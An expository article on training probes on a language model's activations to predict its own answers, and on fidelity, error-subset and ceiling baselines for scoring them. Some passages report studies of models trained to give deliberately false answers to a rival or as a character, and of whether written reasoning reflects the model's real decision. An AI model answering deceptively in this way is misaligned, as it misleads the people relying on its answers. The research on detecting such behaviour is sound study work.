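# Measuring how well a probe predicts a language model's own answers: accuracy, precision, recall and their baselines

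## How a probe is trained to predict a model's answer

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. While processing a question, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, that don't appear in the text. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of these activations as input and predicts a label chosen by the researcher. Here, the label is the answer the model will give. The probe's score is usually the share of questions on which its prediction matches the model's answer. How good a given score is depends on how often the model gives each answer, which mistakes the probe makes, and how well one could guess the model's answer from the question alone.

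The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and compared these classifiers to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, probe error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they measured, which shows that the image's category was much easier to pick out in that layer than in the input.

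Language researchers were training classifiers of this kind at around the same time, perhaps starting in 2015. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys research in which people mostly looked for linguistic properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Predicting the model's own answer uses the same procedure with a different label. This label comes from the model's text, so nobody has to annotate anything by hand.

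### Which activations to read

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters the first layer as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds to that vector. The running sum is called the "residual stream", and most probes read from it. The residual stream has one vector for every token at every layer. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) stored the activations of Google's Gemma-4-31B at a single token of each prompt. This gave 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each, or about 333,000 numbers per prompt. A simple probe reads only one vector, so the researcher has to choose a token and a layer.

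A probe usually takes as input the vector at the last token of the prompt. A token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so this is the first vector that can reflect the whole question, and the model has not yet started its answer. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested probes at every token of the question on one reading-comprehension dataset. Probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing, and performance rose markedly at the final tokens.

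Other researchers probe the model during its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained separate probes at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning ends. Predicting the answer from late positions is easier but less interesting, because the text may already state it. Probes at early positions sometimes fail. In an arithmetic experiment, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found no single linear probe that could reliably recover the eventual result digit at the end of the prompt, or even two thirds of the way through the reasoning.

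There doesn't seem to be a general rule for which layer to probe, though early layers tend to do badly. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave a small Gemma model three-digit additions and used probes to predict the first digit of the sum it would write. Their better probes improved with depth and levelled off at around 92% accuracy in the last four or five of 26 layers. Ashok and May mostly used layer 18 of 32 in Llama3.1-8B, but found that the choice between middle and late layers depends on the dataset.

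Training changes the probe's weights and keeps the model's weights frozen, a condition Alain and Bengio insisted on. If training also changed the model, the model's activations would shift to suit the probe, and the probe's score would describe the altered model instead of the original. The altered model might also answer the questions differently, which would make the recorded answers out of date. Freezing the model also allows activations collected in one pass through the questions to be reused for any number of probes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports fitting 7,744 classifiers on two versions of a model.

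### Building the probe step by step

The questions used to train a probe need a small, fixed set of possible answers, so that the probe has something definite to predict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used four tasks with two possible answers each, such as judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each task had 500 questions for training and 500 for testing, which is a typical scale. Ashok and May found that fewer than a thousand training examples were often enough.

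The researcher runs the model on every question and records its final answer as the label. For example, when Ashok and May asked Llama3.1-8B what osteoclasts do, it wrote a couple of sentences about cells that break down bone and then picked option B. The label for that question is B, and it would still be B if the answer key listed A. Cox and colleagues shuffled which option carried which letter and afterwards translated the letters back into "yes" and "no", so that their probes had to predict the content of the answer and could not rely on a model's bias toward the letter A.

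For each question, the researcher saves the activation vector at the chosen token and layer. The dataset is then a table with one row per question, containing the vector's few thousand numbers and one label. Many researchers also standardise each activation column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training questions only.

**Fit the classifier.** The standard choice is logistic regression. Write $x$ for the stored vector, $w$ for a vector of weights of the same length and $b$ for a constant. The probe's estimate of the probability that the model will answer yes is

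$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The product $w \cdot x$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function $\sigma$ squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1. The probe predicts yes when $p$ is at least 0.5, which is the same as saying that $w \cdot x + b$ is not negative. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ with the lowest average cross-entropy over the $n$ training questions,

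$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\bigr],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the model answered yes to question $i$ and 0 if it answered no. Suppose the weighted sum for some question comes to 2. Then $p$ is 0.88. If the model did answer yes, the question adds 0.13 to the sum in the brackets' place; if it answered no, 2.13. Confident mistakes are expensive. Esakkiraja and colleagues used this recipe, leaving out the constant $b$, with $y = 1$ when the model called an external tool and $y = 0$ when it did not. With more than two possible answers, each answer gets its own weights and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one.

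**Researchers should test a probe on held-out questions, which they did not use to fit it.** A probe on Gemma-4-31B has 5,376 weights and a constant. With only 500 training questions, a linear classifier of that size can normally match every training label, even if the labels are random. Its score on those questions is therefore almost no evidence of how well it predicts the model's answers to other questions. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights, which limits this kind of memorising, but they should still report the held-out score.

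Closely related examples should stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that read many tokens from each reasoning text. Tokens from the same text closely resemble each other, so the data are split by question, with all of a question's tokens in the same set. Sion generated 16 variants of each puzzle and kept them together for a similar reason.

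Test questions can also leak through the choice of layer. Someone who tries thirty layers and reports the one that did best on the test questions has used those questions to choose the probe. Choosing the layer on a third set of questions, the validation set, avoids this. In one experiment in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used 11,835 model responses for training, 1,930 for selection and 2,960 for the final test. Their probes predicted whether a forecast would turn out correct, but the same procedure applies here. Cox and colleagues instead report the layer with the highest test score, which probably inflates their weaker results slightly.

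### Other kinds of probe

A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. It averages the activations over the questions the model answered "yes" to, subtracts the average over those it answered "no" to, and scores a new question by how closely its activations align with the resulting direction. A small neural network adds a layer between the activations and the prediction, so it can pick up patterns that a weighted sum would miss. Sun and colleagues tried a version with a layer 512 units wide. An attention-pooling probe reads many tokens at once, learns how much weight to give each, and classifies the weighted average.

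Pooling matters most for long reasoning texts. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final multiple-choice answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, from points throughout the reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance, but attention-pooling probes worked. Single-token probes have succeeded elsewhere, but the tasks differ. Cox and colleagues always read the same token, right before the reasoning starts, whereas a probe that must work anywhere in a long text may be given a token that doesn't contain the answer.

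Another argument for keeping the probe simple is that a linear probe can recover only what the activations already encode linearly, according to *Grounding Probes* (2026), while a probe with several layers can compute the target on its own. This difference matters little to someone who only wants good predictions, but it matters more when the score is supposed to reveal something about the model.

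Simple can also be too simple. Sun and colleagues tried a probe that output a single number and rounded it to the nearest digit, and it failed at every layer, although logistic regression on the same activations did well. They found the digits arranged roughly in a circle, which a straight scale from 0 to 9 fits badly. (They call the failed version the "linear probe". In most other papers that name covers logistic regression too.)

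### What such probes are for

The most obvious use of a probe that reads the end of the prompt is to flag a behaviour before the model generates any of it. Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether a model would refuse a request, and others to predict whether its output would break a required format. On a mix of malicious and harmless prompts, a refusal probe that could abstain when unsure made a prediction in 83% of cases and was right in over 90% of those. On a set of questions that may or may not have an answer, it made a prediction only about 15% of the time. Esakkiraja and colleagues could accurately predict tool calls before the first reasoning token, which is useful to know before an agent acts. Running a probe adds very little computation. As *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) points out, the model has to process the prompt anyway, so reading the activations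 requires no extra pass. A linear probe then needs only a single weighted sum.

Probes can also save money. Reasoning models write a lot, and they can be stopped early if a probe can predict their final answer. Ashok and May used a confident probe's prediction in place of the model's answer on 27 text-classification datasets. This cut the cost of generation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. On MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of mostly factual questions, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once their probe was 95% confident, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens with the same loss of accuracy.

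A third group of researchers wants to check whether a model's written reasoning reflects its decision. If a probe can predict the answer before the reasoning begins, the reasoning may not have produced that answer. Boppana and colleagues compared their probe with a second language model that read only the reasoning written so far and named the answer it suggested. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was much more accurate early in the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the second model improved roughly together, as one would expect if the first model were still working out the problem.

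All of these uses depend on predicting what this particular model will do, including where it will go wrong.

### A table of predictions against outputs

After the probe makes its predictions on the test questions, one can count how often they match the model's answers. In an invented example with 1,000 yes/no test questions, the model answers yes to 800 and no to 200. The probe predicts yes for 780 of the questions the model answered yes to, and for 120 of those it answered no to.

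| | Probe predicts yes | Probe predicts no | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Model answers yes** | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| **Model answers no** | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each row holds the questions to which the model gave one answer, and each column those for which the probe predicted one. The correct answers to the questions appear nowhere in the table. The probe and the model agree in the top left cell, where both have yes, and in the cell with 80 questions, where both have no. The overall agreement is

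$$\frac{780 + 80}{1000} = 0.86.$$

We need a baseline to judge whether 0.86 is a good score, even though it looks respectable. Belinkov makes the same point by imagining a probe that scores 87.8 and asking, "Is that a high/low number?"

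## Agreement with the model's output and agreement with the truth

Whether 0.86 is a good score depends first on what the probe should predict. Researchers train probes on the same activations to predict three things that are easy to mix up:

- the model's output, which is the answer the language model actually gave
- the true answer, which is the one the dataset counts as correct, whatever the model said
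- whether the model is correct, a label one gets by comparing its output with the true answer

In an example from Sun and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, the small model from their addition experiments, had to work out how much flour someone has if they had 758 pounds at home and bought 771, 611 and 505 pounds more. The total is 2,645 pounds, but the model answered 2,745. A probe that predicts 7 for the hundreds digit matches the model's output, and one that predicts 6 matches the true answer. A probe for correctness should predict "incorrect", which doesn't specify what the model will write instead of 2,645.

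In yes/no tasks, any two of the true answer, the model's answer and whether the model is correct determine the third. If the true answer is yes and the model is wrong, then it answered no. With ten digits or four options there are several wrong answers, so knowing the true answer and that the model will miss it isn't enough to predict the output.

Fidelity is the probe's agreement with the model's output, which was 0.86 in the earlier example. Scoring the same predictions against the true answers gives a different number. The two scores can differ only on the questions the model gets wrong, called the error subset, because on all other questions the output and the true answer are the same.

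### Splitting fidelity in two

Suppose the model answers a share $a$ of $n$ test questions correctly. Write $F_{\text{right}}$ for the probe's fidelity on those questions and $F_{\text{wrong}}$ for its fidelity on the error subset. The probe then matches the output $a n F_{\text{right}}$ times on the first part and $(1-a) n F_{\text{wrong}}$ times on the second. Adding these and dividing by $n$ gives the overall fidelity,

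$$F = a\,F_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,F_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The better the model, the less the error subset counts. Take 1,000 questions of which the model gets 900 right, so that $a = 0.90$, and two invented probes:

| | Fidelity on the 900 the model gets right | Fidelity on the 100 it gets wrong | Overall fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe that always gives the true answer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
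| Probe that often anticipates the mistakes | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The second probe matches 828 outputs in the first group and 72 in the second, which also makes 900, so the last column alone doesn't distinguish the two probes. But the first probe has no information about this model in particular. An answer key written without running the model would do just as well. The first probe also fails on exactly the questions where predicting the model's behaviour would be most useful.

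Reporting accuracy against the true answer next to fidelity helps a bit. Call that accuracy $T$, and let $T_{\text{wrong}}$ be its value on the error subset. The questions the model gets right contribute equally to both scores, so they cancel:

$$F - T = (1-a)\,(F_{\text{wrong}} - T_{\text{wrong}}).$$

The two scores can therefore never differ by more than $1-a$. For a model that is right 99% of the time, a probe's accuracy against the outputs and its accuracy against the truth will lie within one percentage point of each other, whichever of the two it predicts. In a yes/no task, a prediction in the error subset that doesn't match the output must match the truth, so $T_{\text{wrong}} = 1 - F_{\text{wrong}}$, and one can solve for the missing number:

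$$F_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{F - T}{2(1-a)}.$$

If the task in the table has two answers, the second probe's accuracy against the truth is 0.856, and the formula gives 0.72. The formula is useful when a paper reports only totals, but it is unreliable for very accurate models. With $a = 0.99$, a rounding error of 0.005 in $F$ changes the result by 0.25.

Reporting fidelity on the error subset directly, along with the number of questions in it, is much better. That number is often small. A test set of 500 questions, the size Cox and colleagues used, contains 50 errors if the model is right 90% of the time. A measured fidelity of 0.72 on 50 questions has a 95% margin of roughly 0.12 either way. *Legible Failures* (2026), which tested models on picking the right one of eight items in their prompt, had between 63 and 178 wrong trials per model in its test data. It set a minimum number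 of wrong trials in advance, and every model it reports a result for had at least twice that many. Setting a minimum in advance seems sensible because it guards against reading too much into a score based on a dozen mistakes.

### Do probes really follow the truth when the model errs?

A fair amount of evidence suggests that a model's activations often contain the true answer even when the model is not going to give it, so the probe that always gives the true answer is more than a hypothetical case.

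*Legible Failures* tested whether a linear probe could identify the correct item on trials where the model had named another one. The probe's median accuracy across 14 models was 0.29, compared with 0.125 for guessing, and its accuracy was above that baseline on 12 of them. The highest accuracy was 0.65, on OPT-1.3B. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when the model had picked the wrong candidate, a probe on the final layer identified the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the chance rate.

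In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which one. At an early stage of the model's training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. This probe would be nearly useless for predicting the model's output. The two can agree only when both are right, which happens in at most 11.1% of cases, or when both are wrong, which happens in at most 1.7%, so the probe's fidelity is below 13%.

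Researchers had noticed such disagreements some years earlier, and a few concluded that language models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by comparing the answer the model gave the higher probability with the answer from a linear probe, trained on the model's activations to recognise correct answers. The probe was more accurate on all three datasets, by less than a percentage point for GPT-J on one of them and by more than 20 points on CREAK, a collection of true and false factual claims.

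In most of the disagreements, either the model or the probe had low confidence. On two of the datasets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. CREAK had more of them, but it also had many plain probe errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the comparison was a little unfair to the models, because the probe was trained on many labelled examples and the models were given none. After they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same kind of data, its answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets. So a disagreement between a truth probe and the model's output does not by itself show that the probe has found what the model "really" believes.

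All of these probes were trained with the true answer as the label. A probe trained on the model's output should have higher fidelity, but it may still learn to predict the truth. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) trained a probe to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the model's chosen option 17.4% of the time and the correct option 69.7% of the time, which is close to the result for the answer-key probe in the table. Any probe that decodes an answer before the model begins to reason may likewise be predicting the correct answer rather than the model's own.

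### What the training labels leave open

Kirin's result is less surprising if the model answers nearly every training question correctly. The output labels and the truth labels are then nearly identical, so a classifier fitted to one will be nearly the same as a classifier fitted to the other. Either one will learn whichever pattern in the activations is easier to pick up.

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to answer as one of two characters, named in the prompt, when judging whether a sum is correct. "Alice" adds correctly, while "Bob" believes that the first digit of every sum is one higher than it is. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could have learned to predict either the correct answer or, in their words, "what the model will output", because the two agree on those prompts. To find out which, Mallen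 and Belrose tested their probes on Bob's prompts, scoring only the sums where Alice and Bob disagree. The probes mostly kept predicting Alice's judgement while the model gave Bob's. Mallen and Belrose wanted this result because they were looking for a way to get true answers from a model that gives false ones, but it is a failure for anyone who wants to predict the model's own answers.

A probe fitted to the truth can also end up predicting the model's output instead. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards gave false answers to rivals on every test trial. Jayabahu fitted a probe for the secret bit on ally trials only and scored it on rival trials by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case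 above a random negative one (0.5 means no discrimination). At the final layer the AUROC was 0.006, so the probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards. It would have scored 0.994 as a predictor of the model's false answers, although it was never trained on them. On ally trials the truth and the answer the task calls for are identical, and the probe happened to follow the answer the task calls for.

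Layer depth may explain much of the difference between these two results. Mallen and Belrose got their best transfer of truth in the middle layers and found more dependence on the character in later ones. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes ranked rival trials perfectly by the truth at earlier layers, and the ranking reversed only at later ones. This pattern is plausible because the last layers have to produce the output. It would suggest that late layers are the safer choice for fidelity, but both experiments used models trained or instructed to answer falsely, and ordinary mistakes may look different inside a model.

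Checking the probe on more questions of the same kind doesn't help. With one prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on rival trials their AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986. Including training questions on which the labels differ does help. When Jayabahu fitted probes for the secret bit on ally and rival trials together, the AUROC on rival trials rose to 1.000. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the separated labels may not account for the whole improvement. For fidelity, too, the training set should contain a good number of the model's errors, with the erroneous outputs as labels.

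### Gemma's three-digit sums

Sun and colleagues did this in their addition experiment, which makes their figure of 92% more informative than most. When adding three-digit numbers, Gemma 2 2B made 3,329 mistakes on 319,972 sums with totals below 1,000, an error rate of 1.04%, and all but one of these mistakes had the wrong first digit. A test set of 240 random sums would contain only two or three errors, so an answer key would match the model's output about 99% of the time, and 92% would be a poor score for a probe.

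They instead selected 800 sums so that each first digit from 2 to 9 appeared 100 times in the model's output and right and wrong answers were about equally common. They trained the probes on 70% of the sums and tested them on the other 30%. The probes read the residual stream at the equals sign, right before the model writes the result. In this sample, the true digit matches the model's output only about half the time, and always guessing the same digit matches it about one time in eight. Logistic regression, the small neural network and a "circular" probe that reads the digit as an angle all reached the 92%.

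They don't report fidelity on the error subset, but the balancing makes it possible to put a floor under it. With $a = 0.5$, even a perfect score on the correct half contributes only 0.50 to the total. The remaining 0.42 has to come from the errors, so

$$F_{\text{wrong}} \ge \frac{0.92 - 0.50}{0.50} = 0.84.$$

When Gemma was about to write a wrong first digit, the probe therefore predicted that digit at least about 84% of the time. Because the test set was balanced, 92% is not the fidelity to expect on ordinary sums. That depends almost entirely on $F_{\text{right}}$, which could be anywhere from 84% to 100%. Reporting fidelity separately for right and wrong answers would have shown both how often the probe predicts Gemma's wrong digits and how well it does on ordinary sums.

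Sun and colleagues also trained the same types of probe on the same sums to predict the true first digit. Accuracy was again above 90%, so by the same arithmetic these probes must have found the true digit in at least 80% of the cases where the model got it wrong. The activations at the equals sign apparently let simple classifiers recover both the digit the model will write and the correct one.

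Sun and colleagues tested whether the second result could be explained by the probe reading the two numbers in the prompt from the activations and adding them itself. They trained small neural networks to decode each digit of the two numbers at layer 5 of 26. Accuracy was at least 95% for five of the six digits and 88% for the other. If probes could learn to add from a few hundred examples, they should have been able to predict the true sum at layer 5, where both numbers could be decoded. But accuracy on the true sum became high only in deep layers.

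This is decent evidence against a probe that does all of the addition itself. It doesn't rule out one that finishes a sum the model has partly done, and Sun and colleagues conclude something similar, that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result. The objection is much weaker against the 92%, because a probe that simply added correctly would match only the half of the outputs that are correct.

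The two accuracies differ more in less controlled settings. When Gemma worked through word problems and wrote each step as an equation, the better probes for its output still reached about 92% accuracy, while those for the true result reached between 80% and 90%. Sun and colleagues then let the model reason in ordinary sentences and applied probes trained on bare sums. Logistic regression predicted the digit the model was about to write with 87% accuracy, but the true digit with only 64%, so reporting one figure as the other would introduce an error of 23 points.

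### Where the word "fidelity" comes from

The idea of scoring a simple model by its agreement with a complicated one is older than language models. In the 1990s, researchers tried to make neural networks understandable by extracting rules from them. Craven and Shavlik (1995), for example, turned trained networks into decision trees. Such a tree can describe the network well and still give wrong answers, if the network gives the same ones, so the tree's agreement with the network had to be scored separately from its accuracy. People now call such a simple stand-in a surrogate model.

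In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations of AI systems, and found that fidelity was the quality addressed most often. Thirty-four of the publications include checks of whether a surrogate reproduces the original model's outputs. The review uses "fidelity" broadly, however, for any sign that an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. In the narrower sense used for probe scores, fidelity requires only that the probe's answers match the model's.

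The clearest definition comes from computer security. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, studied attackers who copy a model they can only query from outside. An attacker who wants a useful product cares about accuracy, the share of cases in which the copy gives the true answer. One who wants to study the original's weaknesses cares about fidelity. For a copy $\hat{O}$ of an original $O$, they define this as the probability

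$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[\hat{O}(x) = O(x)\bigr],$$

where $\hat{O}(x)$ and $O(x)$ are the answers to the input $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the inputs come from. The two aims conflict whenever the original is imperfect, because a faithful copy should "replicate the errors of the victim". Fidelity also depends on $\mathcal{D}$. A copy, or a probe, can agree with the original on trivia questions and disagree on legal ones, and only an exact functional copy scores 1 on every distribution. A probe differs from a stolen copy in one respect: it gets the original's internal activations as its input, instead of the original's own input. The score works in the same way.

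Two language models can also agree because both tend to answer correctly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines when an open model can stand in for a closed one whose activations outsiders can't see. It compares how strongly different models favor yes or no on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Between Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, $r^2$ was 0.66, meaning that a straight-line fit to one model's preferences accounted for 66% of the variation in the other's. When the questions were split by their correct answer, $r^2$ fell to 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. A good part of the original agreement therefore came from both models favoring the correct answer.

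The pattern held across their eleven models. The median over pairs was 0.718 on all questions, and 0.498 and 0.407 within the two groups. When they kept only questions that both models answered correctly, it dropped to 0.214 and 0.197. Some of this decrease is a statistical artefact, since restricting the range of two variables usually lowers their correlation, and Chlenski and colleagues offer the last comparison only as a diagnostic. But splitting the questions this way is also a good check for probes. Among yes/no questions whose true answer is yes, the model's output varies only because the model makes mistakes. A probe that always gives the true answer makes the same prediction for all of these questions, so it explains none of that variation. A further check is to use questions that one model answers correctly and another doesn't, so that no single answer key fits both.

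Fidelity may not be the right thing to measure. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) argues that a faithful copy of a model can miss what made the model good. In one experiment, a neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an $R^2$ of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect, and a linear model fitted to the same data reached 0.78. Eshbaugh then trained a second linear model to imitate the network. It matched the network's predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but scored only 0.67 against the real costs, worse than the first linear model. The small part of the network's behaviour that the imitation missed seems to have included what made the network more accurate than the first linear model.

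This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to learn about insurance costs from the imitation, but less so for someone who wants to know what the network will do. Eshbaugh accepts that fidelity is informative about a model's behaviour. The same distinction applies to probes. To get correct answers, one should train and score the probe on correct answers. Fidelity is the right score for predicting what the model will say, for instance to stop it early or flag a refusal. Still, Eshbaugh's example is a good reason to be suspicious of a high overall score, because the missing 8% can be concentrated in the cases one cares about, which for a probe are likely to be the model's errors.

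### Predicting whether the model will be correct

A probe for correctness can help people decide whether to trust the model when they have no answer key. Sun and colleagues built one by running a probe for the model's output alongside a probe for the true digit and flagging an error whenever the two disagreed. They also trained a single network to predict correctness directly. Most versions were more than 90% accurate on the balanced sums, where always guessing "correct" would be 50% accurate. On the word problems, the single network flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps fixed up to 11.8% of the errors, and most wordings of the request spoiled none of the correct steps.

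Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained correctness probes that read only the last token of the question. Formally, for a question $x$ and the model's answer $M(x)$, the probe estimates

$$\mathbf{1}\{\text{Correct}(x, M(x))\},$$

which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. They used difference-of-means probes on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained them on trivia questions. On new trivia questions the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83. The models' own stated confidence did much worse, between 0.50 and 0.64. A classifier that saw only the text of the question did slightly better than the probe for five of the six models, but the probe usually came out ahead on other factual topics, such as naming the country a city is in. None of the methods worked well on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the probes scored between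 0.50 and 0.60.

These probes can't replace a prediction of the output. When one of the models, Mistral 7B, was asked for the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, it answered 1892 instead of 1882. One of the probes gave this question one of its highest scores among those the model got wrong. A better probe would have given it a low score, but nobody could have predicted the answer 1892 from that score. Answers of "I don't know" also counted as incorrect, so a low score can mean either that the model will make something up or that it will decline to answer. One can convert a prediction of correctness into a prediction of the output only in a yes/no task with a known answer key, by taking the true answer when the probe predicts "correct" and the opposite answer when it predicts "incorrect". The resulting fidelity equals the correctness probe's accuracy. If the probe always predicts "correct",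 the converted predictions match the answer key and have a fidelity of $a$.

Correctness probes can also succeed just by recognising hard questions. Kirin used a small model's activations from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles to predict whether its eventual answer would be right, using only texts that had not yet stated an answer. The AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it had written. But on a second set of 1,164 questions, that confidence plus a few simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. To control for difficulty, Kirin paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was detecting something besides difficulty, at least on these puzzles. The same test on GSM8K was inconclusive, partly because the model was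 right about 95% of the time, which left few wrong answers to compare.

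## Recording the model's answer when it can vary or be unreadable

A language model may answer the same question differently on another run, and sometimes nobody can extract an answer from the text it writes. The discussion of fidelity scores so far has left out both problems by treating the model's output as fixed for each question. How the researcher handles them can change a fidelity score by around ten points, even if the probe stays the same.

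### Four possible labels

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, and at high temperatures it often picks less probable ones. A different token early on can lead to different reasoning and a different answer.

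*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ as a sum over all the texts that lead to it,

$$q(a \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,A(y)=a} \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes the text $y$, and $A(y)$ is the answer in that text. Nobody can compute this sum for long texts, so researchers estimate it by running the model several times.

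Suppose that for some yes/no question the model answers yes with probability 0.7. The label could be:

- the most probable answer, which is yes
- one sampled answer, which is yes in 70% of cases
- the most frequent answer among several samples, which is yes about 84% of the time with five samples
- the full distribution, 0.7 for yes and 0.3 for no

Drawing one sample takes the least compute, and Cox and colleagues did this at a temperature of 0.7. Researchers who want the most probable answer often set the temperature to zero instead, which is called greedy decoding. This picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the most probable answer. For example, if the most likely first token has a probability of 0.4 and leads to "no", while three others have a probability of 0.2 each and all lead to "yes", greedy decoding gives "no", but 60% of samples give "yes".

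This is less of a problem when the model answers without reasoning first, because one can read the probabilities of the possible answers directly. Sarfati and colleagues did this with a forecasting model that they forced to answer immediately. The probabilities closely matched the frequencies in samples, with a correlation of 0.982.

Greedy decoding isn't always repeatable either. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many prompts they process together. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B was given the same prompt alone and in four different batches. Four of the five outputs were identical, and the one from a batch of eight diverged at token 58. The test shows that outputs can differ, but one prompt isn't enough to estimate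 how often they do.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a small reasoning model on AIME'24, a maths competition with 30 problems, using 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The model's accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems, across these combinations. With more precise 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. It therefore seems wise to save the activations from the run that produced the answer.

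The best label depends on what the probe is for. A probe meant to predict what a single user will see should be tested on single samples at the temperature that user will get. Several samples per question are better for finding out what the model tends to answer. The choice of label matters much less in training, where single samples are usually good enough because the average cross-entropy is still lowest when the probe outputs the true probabilities. The noise in single samples means the probe needs more training questions, but it doesn't push the probe toward the wrong answer.

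### The highest fidelity a probe can reach

Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the model's most probable answer to $x$. A probe that reads only the prompt makes its prediction before the model has sampled anything. If it predicts $a$, it matches the sampled answer with probability $q(a \mid x)$, which is at most $m(x)$. Guessing at random among several answers doesn't help, since this only averages their probabilities. Over $n$ questions, the expected fidelity is therefore limited to

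$$\mathbb{E}[F] \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(x_i).$$

Take a test set where half the questions have $m = 1$ and the other half are split 0.7/0.3. The ceiling is

$$0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.7 = 0.85.$$

A probe can predict a model's answers better than a second run of the model can, because a rerun sometimes gives the less likely answer, while a good probe can always predict the likelier one. Two runs agree on a split question only if both give the likelier answer or both give the other one, which has a probability of $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Over the whole test set, their agreement rate is 0.79. A probe with a fidelity of 0.82 would do better than a rerun here, and its score would be close to the best possible.

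The highest score a probe can reach also depends on how the label is chosen. A probe that always predicts the model's most probable answer scores 0.85 when the label is a single sample, about 0.92 when it is the most frequent of five samples, and 1.00 when it is the most probable answer. Because the choice of label alone can change the score, fidelity scores from papers that use different labels aren't directly comparable.

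A score can exceed the ceiling by luck. With 500 questions of this kind, the standard deviation from the model's sampling is about 0.015, so a score of 0.87 could easily be chance. A score of 0.95 would suggest that the test answers had leaked to the probe. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, recommend comparing scores with the ceiling as a check on classifiers in general.

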